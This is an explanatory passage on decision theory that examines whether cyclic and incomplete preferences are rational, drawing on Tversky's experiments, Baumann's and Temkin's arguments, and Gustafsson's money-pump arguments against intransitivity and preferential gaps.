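*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates a flaw in Tversky's definition of preference with a story about a student and his adviser. They meet three times a week, and he always offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She picks whichever is closer. She teaches next to A on Mondays, next to B on Wednesdays and next to C on Fridays, so her ranking is ABC, then BCA, then CAB. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices seem to form a cycle although each day's ranking is transitive, as in the Condorcet paradox, with days in place of voters.

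The story suggests a better test. If someone has some ranking on every occasion, then whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Suppose she chooses A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. Her ranking must then have both features at least 80% of the time, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, where P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y,

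P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% fails, although Tversky's measure would show no violation.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects. Six violated at least one of the inequalities, but chance could not readily explain the violations of only one of them. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already reported in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of the violations Tversky found by his own measure was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Of the 54 sets of choices, two failed the test significantly, both from the same student.

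These results remove most of the evidence for cyclical preferences that came from Tversky's gambles. They do not establish that people's preferences are transitive, because the test can miss cycles. Someone who alternated between a cycle and its reverse would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but prefer the simpler model.

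Other experiments provide better evidence of cycles. Suppose there are three lotteries. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. All three have an expected value of $5. If they are drawn independently, there is a 5/9 chance that the first pays more than the second, and the same chance that the second pays more than the third and that the third pays more than the first. Anyone who always chooses the likelier winner will therefore choose in a cycle. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, designed lotteries around this idea and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. *Identifying non-transitive preferences* uses response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise, and reports that some people's preferences are non-transitive.

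None of this settles whether such people are rational. Tversky doubted that his subjects were irrational, because comparing options one criterion at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer. It fails when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as he had done. But this only defends the method as a shortcut, and a person who uses it can agree that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The philosophers' examples are meant to show something stronger, that a person could think carefully about a cycle in their preferences and still have no reason to give it up.

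### Many small steps

In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he receives $10,000 if he turns it up by one setting, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up. By the end, he is in such pain that he would gladly return his fortune to be back at 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

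Suppose that we could measure both the pain and the money on one scale. If the money outweighed the extra pain at every step, then all the money would outweigh all the pain. He thinks that it doesn't, so the extra pain must outweigh the $10,000 in at least one step. This could be true even of a step that he can't feel, because, like the coffee drinker with his 401 cups, he can compare the two settings with a third. Setting 15 may feel the same as setting 0 when setting 16 does not.

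The self-torturer's case is still hard because he cares about how the current feels, so an ammeter would not settle it as a kitchen scale might settle the coffee case. If two settings feel the same to him in every direct comparison, he may deny that one is more painful. Quinn accepted that the man's preferences are cyclic, but thought he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though he would then prefer to go one setting further.

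Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use a similar structure to argue that the relation "better than" is itself intransitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, outlines one version of this spectrum argument. The series begins with three days of severe torture. In each later state, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, which seems worse overall. The series ends with a hangnail that hurts for a very long time. If each state is worse than the one before, transitivity implies that the hangnail is worse than the torture, yet the hangnail seems clearly better. Here the person notices every change, so limited perception does not explain the cycle.

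A defender of transitivity can say that somewhere in the series the next state is neither better nor worse than the one before. One such break is not enough. Suppose that the hangnail is better than the torture, and that every step but one makes things worse. By transitivity, the state just after the exceptional step is better than the hangnail, the hangnail is better than the torture, and the torture is at least as good as the state just before the step. So that step would have to be an improvement, which is even harder to believe. Two breaks avoid this problem. The states between them can be incomparable with those on either side, even though the states after the second break are better than those before the first. This violates negative transitivity but allows ordinary transitivity to hold.

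Keeping transitivity still requires denying that every step makes things worse. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that this sacrifice is worth making. Many philosophers already accept that some options are incomparable. If betterness is transitive, any finite choice still includes at least one option that is no worse than any other, even when some options are incomparable, whereas a cycle can leave every option worse than some other.

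Temkin explains the cycles by claiming that value is essentially comparative, meaning that which considerations matter, and how much, can depend on what we are comparing. He applies this to three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ adds people whose lives are modest but worth living. B contains the same people as A+, all equally well off. Total wellbeing is higher in B than in A, but each of the original people has less. Temkin judges that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A.

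Handfield replies that each judgement assumes a choice between just two populations. If the value of an outcome depends on the available alternatives, a fair test of transitivity should hold those alternatives fixed. Temkin's examples include no cycle among three populations that are all available at once. Temkin objects that under such a test, transitivity would no longer let us apply conclusions from one choice to another. Handfield thinks this loss is tolerable, and adds that if the alternatives can change the ranking, even asymmetry may fail across choices. A+ might be better than A when they are the only two options, but worse when B is also available.

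This reply does not cover every cycle. The employer's rule depends only on the two applicants she is comparing, so it produces the same cycle whether or not the third is available. To defend transitivity against preferences like hers, one has to show that her way of weighing the criteria is a mistake.

### Fred's lunch

Baumann defends preferences of this kind with an example that has only three options instead of a long series. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4, or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes the more expensive dishes better. A price difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but one of $4 does. The numbers show how much each consideration counts for or against the preferred lunch.

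| Preference | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The advantages in taste add up (0.3 and 0.3 make 0.6), but the disadvantages in price do not, so Tversky's condition for transitivity fails. Baumann holds that Fred is not irrational, because he can't do better given what he cares about, and that telling him to have transitive preferences assumes the principle in dispute. Baumann still requires transitivity when only one criterion matters or when every criterion is linear. For example, someone who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana has made a mistake.

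A natural objection is that Fred should score each lunch and compare the scores, which would guarantee transitivity. Baumann answers that there are no such scores, because an option is desirable only in comparison with others. That may be right, but it does not explain Fred's attitude to money. Two differences of $2 count against a lunch by 0.002 in total, while one difference of $4 counts against it by 0.799, about 400 times as much. Baumann says that this is not a failure to notice small amounts. What Fred could do with the money does not explain it either. Suppose that buying the saltimbocca would leave him without his bus fare, while the other lunches would not. That would explain why he prefers pizza to saltimbocca, but it would also give him a strong reason to prefer spaghetti to saltimbocca, and the cycle would disappear. The same is true of any effect that depends only on how much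 money he has left, so Fred needs a reason to care about the difference in price apart from its effects.

Baumann acknowledges that cyclical preferences also conflict with another principle. Suppose Fred's lunch depends on a draw with three equally likely results, and he can choose between two tickets.

| Ticket | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti | Pizza |
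| Second ticket | Spaghetti | Pizza | Saltimbocca |

Whatever the result, Fred prefers the lunch on the first ticket. Yet both tickets give him the same chance of each lunch. He must therefore either prefer one of two equivalent lotteries or give up dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives a preferred outcome whatever happens. Baumann accepts that dominance needs revising. He also restricts rational cycles to options that are all good or all bad, because a cycle through a good, a neutral and a bad option would mean Fred prefers the bad one to the good one.

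The claim that Fred can't do better is doubtful too. Tversky cites evidence that people who discover that their choices form a cycle tend to revise them. Fred could decide that $4 matters less than he thought, or that $2 matters more. Baumann shows how a cycle can arise from an understandable way of weighing things, but not that Fred has good reason to keep it once he sees its consequences.

### Describing the options more finely

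Some preference cycles disappear once we know what the agent cares about. John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses Maurice, whose preferences among visiting Rome, staying at home, and going mountaineering form a cycle. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying at home would be cowardly.

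But staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the mountains. We can therefore distinguish two options:

- staying at home after turning down Rome;
- staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

Maurice prefers the quiet stay at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the cowardly stay at home. These preferences rank the four options without a cycle. They imply that he prefers the quiet stay at home to the cowardly one, which makes sense because only the cowardly one would embarrass him.

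Redescribing options in this way could remove any cycle. Baumann shows that if we always describe an option by what the agent compares it with, Fred prefers "spaghetti, compared with pizza" to "pizza, compared with spaghetti", and so on for the other two pairs. His three preferences then involve six different options, so they can't form a cycle. But if Fred prefers saltimbocca to spaghetti and spaghetti to pizza, nothing follows about saltimbocca and pizza, because comparing those two dishes involves two more options. Transitivity therefore holds whatever Fred prefers among the dishes, so it doesn't constrain his preferences.

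Broome limits redescription by letting us treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in some way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two stays at home count as different outcomes because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Fred gets the same slice of pizza for the same $2 whether he has turned down spaghetti or saltimbocca, so his preferences remain cyclic unless the rejected dish matters to him for some further reason, such as regret.

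This limit makes the test of transitivity depend on judgements about what it is reasonable to care about. Someone who thinks an agent may care about anything, provided its preferences are consistent, can't use this limit. They could instead treat two outcomes as different whenever the agent prefers one to the other. We could then check Maurice's case by asking whether he would be glad to hear, before deciding to stay at home, that the mountain was closed. But Fred could also escape criticism just by caring which dish he had turned down. Transitivity constrains an agent's choices only when combined with an independent account of what the agent's options are.

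### Gaps that look like cycles

Maurice's choices look cyclical because an observer has described his options too coarsely. Even an observer who describes the options correctly can make a similar mistake by treating every choice as a preference.

Nora prefers Cork with the dinner voucher (Cork+) to Cork without it, but has a gap between Ayr and either of them. If she gives up a booking only for one she prefers, she will keep Cork when offered Ayr, keep Ayr when offered Cork+, and exchange Cork for Cork+. An observer who ignores her starting points will conclude that she prefers Cork to Ayr, Ayr to Cork+, and Cork+ to Cork. Only the last of these is a preference she has. Since each exchange gives her a holiday she prefers, and her strict preferences are transitive, no series of such offers can leave her with something worse than she started with.

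In "Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice" (2005), Michael Mandler distinguished preferences as an agent's judgements about what is better for it from preferences as records of what it chooses. Preferences defined by choice are complete but need not be transitive, while judgements may be transitive but need not be complete. If a theorist takes completeness from one kind of preference and transitivity from the other, neither kind need have both properties. On Mandler's account, intransitive choices can therefore be rational even if cyclical judgements are not.

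Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, turn this distinction into a formal model with two relations. The core relation, ≽, contains the comparisons that the agent finds easy, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The other relation, R, records what an observer has seen the agent choose from pairs. It is complete but may be intransitive. Two conditions connect them:

- R agrees with every core preference and every core indifference.
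- If x R y and y ≽ z, or if x ≽ y and y R z, then x R z. A hard choice followed by an easy comparison, in either order, should not lead to a reversal.

For Nora, the core contains her preference for Cork+ over Cork. If an observer has seen her choose Ayr over Cork+, the second condition requires that she might also choose Ayr over Cork. So if she has chosen Cork over Ayr, R must hold in both directions between Cork and Ayr. An observer who has seen only a few of her choices might infer a strict cycle, but one who sees them all will find that she sometimes chooses Ayr over Cork and sometimes Cork over Ayr.

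The model allows strict cycles in R among three options, but only if the agent has no strict core preference between any two of them. Suppose the agent strictly chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and has a core preference for x over y. Then x ≽ y and y R z imply x R z, which contradicts the strict choice of z over x. If Nora had gaps between Cork, Ayr and Tromsø, she could consistently choose Cork over Ayr, Ayr over Tromsø, and Tromsø over Cork, and none of those choices would reveal a core preference.

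Nishimura and Ok also specify how such an agent chooses from a larger set. The agent first discards any option that is worse than another according to its core preferences, then compares the rest using R. If the remaining options form a cycle, it may choose any option in the cycle. With Cork+, Cork and Ayr available, Nora discards Cork and may take either of the others. With Cork, Ayr and Tromsø, she may take any of the three. Fred, by contrast, has a real preference for another option whichever one he chooses.

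Whether an observer sees a gap or a cycle therefore depends partly on how the observer asks. Tversky did not let his subjects say that they had no preference, and Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this because it imposes completeness on every answer. An observer could also vary which option Nora starts with. If she keeps Cork when she holds Cork and Ayr when she holds Ayr, her choice reflects what she already had. Letting people report indifference solves only part of the problem, because Nora and Ian might give the same answer until someone offered them the dinner voucher.

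## How do money pumps work, and do they reach negative transitivity?

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to a sure loss because of its preferences. Here, a loss means paying for something the agent could have kept for free, not just ending up with a less preferred option, since an agent with cyclic preferences will prefer some other option whatever it ends up with. Philosophers first used money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and later tried to extend the argument to agents who violate negative transitivity without having a cycle.

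### The professor and the dean

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the first example of this kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited it to Norman Dalkey. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a version set in the same year, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
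| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to him than rank. He already has an offer of A. The dean lets him exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. He accepts each exchange and ends up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the offers.

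Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so there is a souring X− such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. Under this assumption, the professor would pay some amount for each preferred exchange. If even the smallest coin were too much, the dean could instead ask the professor to accept a small chance of having to pay it.

The pump works even if the dean charges only for the last of the three exchanges, as in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020). Let A− be the full professorship minus $20. The professor trades A for C, C for B, and B for A−.

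### An agent that looks ahead

This pump works on a professor who considers each offer as if it were the last. But being outwitted by someone who knows more doesn't show that he is irrational, so a fair test must let him know all the offers from the start. He can then use backward induction, predicting his later choices and using those predictions to choose now.

- Offer 3 (B for A−): he prefers A− to B, so he would accept.
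- Offer 2 (C for B): accepting would lead to A−, and refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- Offer 1 (A for C): accepting would leave him with C, and refusing with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

He ends up as an assistant professor, which he prefers to the post he started with, and he has paid nothing.

In 2000, Włodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against agents who look ahead. The dean makes three offers in total, repeating any that the professor refuses. Using backward induction, the professor works out that he will end up with A− if he accepts the first offer and B if he refuses it. He prefers A− to B, so he makes all three exchanges and pays.

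This version is weak because the professor has to predict what he would do after an irrational choice. If refusing the first offer is a mistake, it is unclear why he should trust himself to choose well after refusing. And if he expected to choose badly after accepting, refusing might be the better choice.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids the problem by using dominance reasoning instead of backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and each exchange is an improvement whatever it does about the others. After three exchanges, it has the same goods and less money. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this works only if the goods come in units and the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on what it already has. It doesn't work for professorships, for example, because nobody can hold three at once.

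### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler solution, in which the dean asks for money first. The professor holds contract A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the meeting.

1. Pay $20 and keep A, which amounts to choosing A−.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

If he refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing. Backward induction again starts from the end.

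- Offer 3: he would have to choose between C and A. He prefers C, so he would accept.
- Offer 2: accepting would give him B, and refusing would lead to C. He prefers B, so he would accept.
- Offer 1: accepting gives him A−, and refusing would lead to B. He prefers A−, so he pays $20 for a contract he already had.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the meeting, so the argument doesn't depend on what the professor would do after a mistake. It needs only the assumption that, as long as he has made no irrational choice, he remains rational and expects to remain so. The proof has two steps:

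1. Suppose that he could refuse the first two offers without being irrational. He would then be rational at offer 3 and would take C. But he would foresee this at offer 2, and he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would be irrational after all.
2. Suppose that he could refuse the first offer without being irrational. He would then be rational at offer 2 and, by step 1, would take B. But he would foresee this at offer 1, and he prefers A− to B, so refusing offer 1 would be irrational after all.

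He is therefore rationally required to pay.

The same design works on cycles of any length. Quinn's self-torturer, for example, prefers setting 0 of his device to setting 1,000, but prefers each setting above 0 to the one below it. Suppose a trader asks him to pay to stay at 0 for good. If he refuses, the trader will offer him setting 1,000 with all the money that goes with it, then 999, and so on down to 1, until he accepts an offer. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers 1 to 0. He would also accept the offer before it, because he prefers 2 to 1, which he would end up with if he declined. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so he would accept setting 1,000. He prefers 0 to 1,000, so he pays the trader at the start.

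The professor can also end up paying a large sum. Suppose the professor still prefers the same contract in each pair when it costs one cent more than the other. The dean can then offer the contracts in rotation (A, B, C, A and so on), starting with A for $1,000,000.02 and lowering the price by one cent with each offer. A professor who reasons by backward induction must accept the first offer.

The professor can't secure A for free, because he knows he would later give it up, so one might object that he does nothing wrong by paying. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is sensible given the professor's preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves. Nobody stops the professor from refusing all three offers and keeping A. The only reason he won't is that he would prefer C when the third offer came.

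### What the argument assumes

The argument that cyclic preferences are irrational has six assumptions, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out in more technical terms:

- Agents use backward induction, at least at choice points they can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free by walking away.
- Every strict preference survives some small cost.
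- What is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. This is decision-tree separability.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some combination of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

Decision-tree separability matters most at offer 3. The professor might think that he should now keep A, since otherwise he refused to pay $20 for it for nothing. Separability rules out this reasoning, because only A and C remain and he prefers C. Someone who rejects separability can reply that the professor should plan at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to the plan, which is known as resolute choice.

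A money pump also requires a trader to make certain offers, which may not be possible. Some people rank populations in a cycle like Temkin's, in which two of the populations contain the same additional people. To run the pump, a trader would need more than one way of bringing those people into existence. This is impossible if nobody could have existed with a different causal history. Gustafsson rejects that view of personal identity, and his argument against this particular cycle depends on rejecting it.

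Because of the last assumption, it doesn't help the professor that such deans are rare. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. But this also limits what we can predict from the argument. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and someone who has them may never meet a trader who exploits them. There is also evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely. Gustafsson does not count this against the argument, because people who escape by revising their preferences seem to have learned its lesson.

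### Beliefs and preferences

Money pumps resemble Dutch books, but they are used to argue for conditions on preference, such as transitivity, while Dutch books are used to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose that a woman is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1. Her mistake is that her degrees of belief add up to more than 100%. Nothing is wrong with her preference for more money over less. The professor, by contrast, is uncertain about nothing but has cyclic preferences.

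*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that being open to a Dutch book shows that a person has contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. He was not concerned with the danger of meeting a crooked bookmaker, because such people are rare and one can refuse to deal with them.

Gustafsson argued in 2013 that money pumps similarly reveal a deeper flaw. If the professor had to choose once from all three contracts, he would prefer another to whichever he chose. Levy objects that this assumes his preferences between pairs also hold when all three options are available. Broome's Maurice, for example, can choose Rome from the full set without preferring another option, because choosing Rome over both staying at home and mountaineering seems cultured, not cowardly. This objection works for Maurice but is less convincing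 for the professor, because he compares the contracts by rank and salary, and neither changes when a third contract is available.

### A violation without a cycle

Write X ∼ Y when the agent is indifferent between X and Y. If an agent's preferences are complete, it can violate negative transitivity in only three ways:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A
- A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A
- A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A

Luce's coffee drinker is an example of the last pattern if he is indifferent between cups that taste the same to him. Let A be cup 0, B cup 60 and C cup 30. He prefers A to B but can't tell C from either, so his preferences violate negative transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences.

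The standard pump would offer him C for A, B for C, and then A− for B. He might accept the first two offers on a whim and then pay to get A back. But he is indifferent about those first two trades, so his preferences don't require him to make them. A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step rather than merely permit it, so this pump is not forcing.

The Upfront Money Pump fails too.

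- Offer 3 (C for A): he might take either.
- Offer 2 (B for A): refusing would lead to A or C. He prefers A to B and likes C as much as B, so he would refuse.
- Offer 1 (pay to keep A): refusing would lead to A or C, free of charge. He prefers A to A− and likes C at least as much as A−, so he refuses.

He ends up with cup 0 or cup 30 and pays nothing. At the first two offers, he follows a rule that Gustafsson calls dominance backward induction, which compares the results that each option might rationally lead to. Under this rule, choosing X over Y is irrational if every such result of Y is at least as good as every such result of X, and at least one of Y's is better than one of X's.

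### Souring the options until a cycle appears

One way to repair the argument is to attach small costs to the options, which turns the two indifferences into strict preferences.

1. The coffee drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 60, so he would still prefer it at some price. Suppose that he would at 20 cents, and let A− be cup 0 for 20 cents. Then A− ≻ B.
2. He is indifferent between cup 30 and cup 0 when both are free. A− is worse than cup 0 only in price, so C ≻ A−.
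3. He would still prefer cup 30 to A− if cup 30 had some smaller price. Let C− be cup 30 for 10 cents. Then C− ≻ A−.
4. He is indifferent between cup 60 and cup 30 when both are free, so B ≻ C−.

He now has a cycle, B ≻ C− ≻ A− ≻ B, so the Upfront Money Pump works on him. The café gives him cup 60 for free and then makes three offers in turn: keep it for 5 cents, exchange it for cup 30 at 10 cents, or exchange it for cup 0 at 20 cents. At the last offer, he would pay 20 cents for cup 0 because it tastes noticeably better than cup 60. At the second, he would rather pay 10 cents for cup 30 than 20 cents for cup 0, because they taste the same. Cups 60 and 30 also taste the same to him, so at the first offer he pays 5 cents to keep the cup he already had rather than 10 cents for cup 30.

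The difficulty is that steps 2 and 4 rely on the following principle, where Y− is a souring of Y:

If X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Y−, then X ≻ Y−.

This principle is a special case of transitivity, so the argument seems to assume part of what it is meant to prove. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a traveller who would not accept the principle. She is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1, but she prefers the free trip to Boston to the one that costs $1. If her preferences are a counterexample to transitivity, they are also a counterexample to the principle.

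Even the coffee drinker violates the principle if extra sugar counts as a souring, because he does not prefer cup 30 to cup 60. The argument is more persuasive if the principle applies only to payments. Someone who cares about taste and money has no reason to pay more for a cup that tastes the same, so the coffee drinker can accept steps 2 and 4 without first accepting transitivity. The traveller can't do the same, because a dollar's difference does not give her a preference between two different cities.

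Gustafsson replies that if her indifference persists despite a cost of $1, it behaves like a preferential gap, and a pump designed for gaps will work on it. That may be true, but then the case against travellers like her depends entirely on the pump against gaps.

Gustafsson also has a pump that avoids the disputed principle, but it works only if A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Let C+ be a sweetening of C that is worse than B. The argument assumes only that the sweetening does not make C+ worse than A. The agent holds A, and the trader offers it A−, B, C+ and C in turn. At the last offer, the agent might end up with A or C. C+ is better than C and at least as good as A, so the agent would accept C+ at the offer before. It prefers B to C+, so it would accept B before that, and it prefers A− to B, so it pays at the start. This pump doesn't work on the coffee drinker because he is indifferent between B and C.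 If the café adds a cent to cup 30, he may prefer it to cup 60 and would then refuse the second offer.

### Three gambles

The other repair, which Gustafsson published in 2010, uses uncertainty instead of sourings. It involves three gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

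The argument assumes a dominance principle, on which an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble's result is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. Suppose again that A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A.

- G₁ is better than G₂ in event 1 (A rather than B) and equally good in the other two, so G₁ ≻ G₂.
- G₂ is better than G₃ in event 3 and equally good in the other two, so G₂ ≻ G₃.
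- G₃ is better than G₁ in event 2 and equally good in the other two, so G₃ ≻ G₁.

The agent's strict preferences among the gambles form a cycle. A trader can give it G₁ and run the Upfront Money Pump, asking for a small payment to keep G₁ and then offering G₂ and G₃.

The traveller who rejects the principle about sourings can still accept dominance, so this argument does not assume what she disputes. Gustafsson acknowledges that using dominance here may make his argument for independence circular, because that argument relies on transitivity and dominance is close to independence.

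One can also question dominance. If the three events are equally likely, the gambles are like Fred's lunch tickets, which offer the same chances although dominance favours one of them. Baumann responded by revising dominance. The coffee drinker could do the same, but he would have to deny that G₁ is better than G₂, even though G₁ might get him a better coffee and can't get him a worse one.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, finds two problems in applying dominance, though he does not challenge the principle itself. The first is that a trader can't control what probabilities the agent assigns to the events. Even if the trader uses a roulette wheel, the agent may not believe it is fair. If the agent is certain that event 1 will not happen, it no longer has a reason to prefer G₁ to G₂, and the cycle disappears. Mongin calls the remaining preferences well behaved, which goes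 too far. G₁ and G₂ are equally good in both remaining events, so the agent should be indifferent between them, yet it still prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. In any case, the trader needs only three events that the agent considers possible, and these should not be hard to find.

The second problem, which Mongin considers deeper, is that preferences can depend on which event happens. A climber is choosing between three mountains for next year: Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m). He does not know how fit he will be. All three will be equally dull if he is in excellent condition and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre condition. If his condition is fair, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them. If the three events are these levels of fitness, only one event produces a strict preference, so there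 is only one strict preference among the gambles and no cycle.

The trader could use the colours of a roulette wheel instead. Mongin replies that the possible states must cover everything the climber is uncertain about. A colour alone does not determine what he prefers, so there are nine states, one for each combination of fitness and colour.

This is correct, but the climber's preferences among the gambles still form a cycle. Suppose that events 1, 2 and 3 are red, blue and green, and that A is Mont Blanc, B Gran Paradiso and C Monte Rosa. G₁ is better than G₂ if the climber's condition is fair and the wheel stops on red, and the two are equally good in the other eight states, so G₁ ≻ G₂ by dominance. Similarly, G₂ ≻ G₃ because of the state with fair condition and green, and G₃ ≻ G₁ because of the state with fair condition and blue. This holds as long as he considers these three states possible.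 Mongin's objection is stronger for another of his examples, an agent so superstitious about colours that the wheel itself changes which prizes it prefers. A trader would then need some other device that the agent does not care about.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Both repairs depend on real indifference, so they do not work on Nora. She prefers Cork with the dinner voucher (A) to Cork without it (B), and has a preferential gap between each of these and Ayr (C).

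Let A− be Cork with the voucher and a €5 surcharge. Nora prefers A− to B, Cork without the voucher, as the souring argument requires. The argument fails at the next step, which is to conclude that she prefers Ayr to A−. Since her strict preferences are transitive, she would then also have to prefer Ayr to B, and she doesn't.

The gambles do not produce a cycle either. G₁ gives her a better result than G₂ in event 1, but she has a gap between their results in the other two events. Dominance does not apply, because it requires at least as good a result in every event. If the events are equally likely and a set of utility functions represents her preferences, each function gives all three gambles the same expected utility, so she is indifferent between them.

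Gustafsson extends both repairs to any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, without assuming completeness. If these arguments succeed, rational preferences must be Suzumura consistent. For an agent with complete preferences, negative transitivity follows. Suppose that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but not X ≽ Z. By completeness, Z ≻ X, which makes a forbidden cycle. Weak preference must therefore be transitive, and for complete preferences this implies negative transitivity. But Nora's preferences are already Suzumura consistent, so she can accept all of these arguments and keep her preference gaps. Showing that she is irrational would require an independent argument for completeness, which Gustafsson tries to provide with a separate money pump.

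## Is there a money pump against preferential gaps?

Gustafsson has designed a money pump against preferential gaps, but it forces a loss only on agents that follow a particular rule of caution, and it is doubtful that a rational agent must follow that rule. The rest of his project depends on this pump. He argued in an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* all assume completeness, so they apply to Nora only if he first shows that her gaps are irrational.

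### A swap and a swap back

The simplest attempt, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, needs only two offers. Suppose that Nora has booked a week in Cork, and that her gap between Cork and Ayr survives small fees on either holiday. A travel agent tells her in advance that he will make these offers:

1. Exchange Cork for Ayr, free of charge.
2. If she has accepted, exchange Ayr for Cork with a €5 fee.

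If she accepts both offers, she pays €5 for a booking she already had. Let A be Cork, A− be Cork with the €5 fee, and B be Ayr. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, because only one of the holidays, Cork, also appears in a soured version, A−.

Nora's preferences allow both swaps but require neither. At offer 2 she has a gap between Ayr and Cork with the fee, so neither choice would be irrational. At offer 1 she can't use backward induction to predict that choice, and she does not prefer Cork to Ayr, so she may accept that swap too. But she could also keep Cork, or take Ayr and stay with it, without turning down anything she prefers. The professor with cyclic preferences, by contrast, preferred what the dean was selling at every step. Nora can therefore lose money in Chang's pump, but she doesn't have to, and the travel agent may only exchange one holiday for another without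 collecting the fee.

### Why Gustafsson blames the swap to Ayr

If Nora does make both swaps, she has knowingly wasted €5, and Gustafsson wants to locate her mistake. He assumes for the moment that her beliefs and preferences are rational, and reasons as follows:

1. Making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the principle of rational decomposition.
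3. The swap back to Cork is not irrational. By then only Ayr and Cork with the fee remain, and she prefers neither. This step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only what she can still reach matters.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the swap to Ayr is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to choose later, but not on what it will in fact choose. This is the principle of future-choice independence.
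6. So the swap to Ayr is irrational even if she would then stay with Ayr.

He defends rational decomposition by arguing that nobody can make a whole sequence of choices at once. If none of Nora's individual choices broke a rule, a rule against the whole sequence could never have stopped her from completing it.

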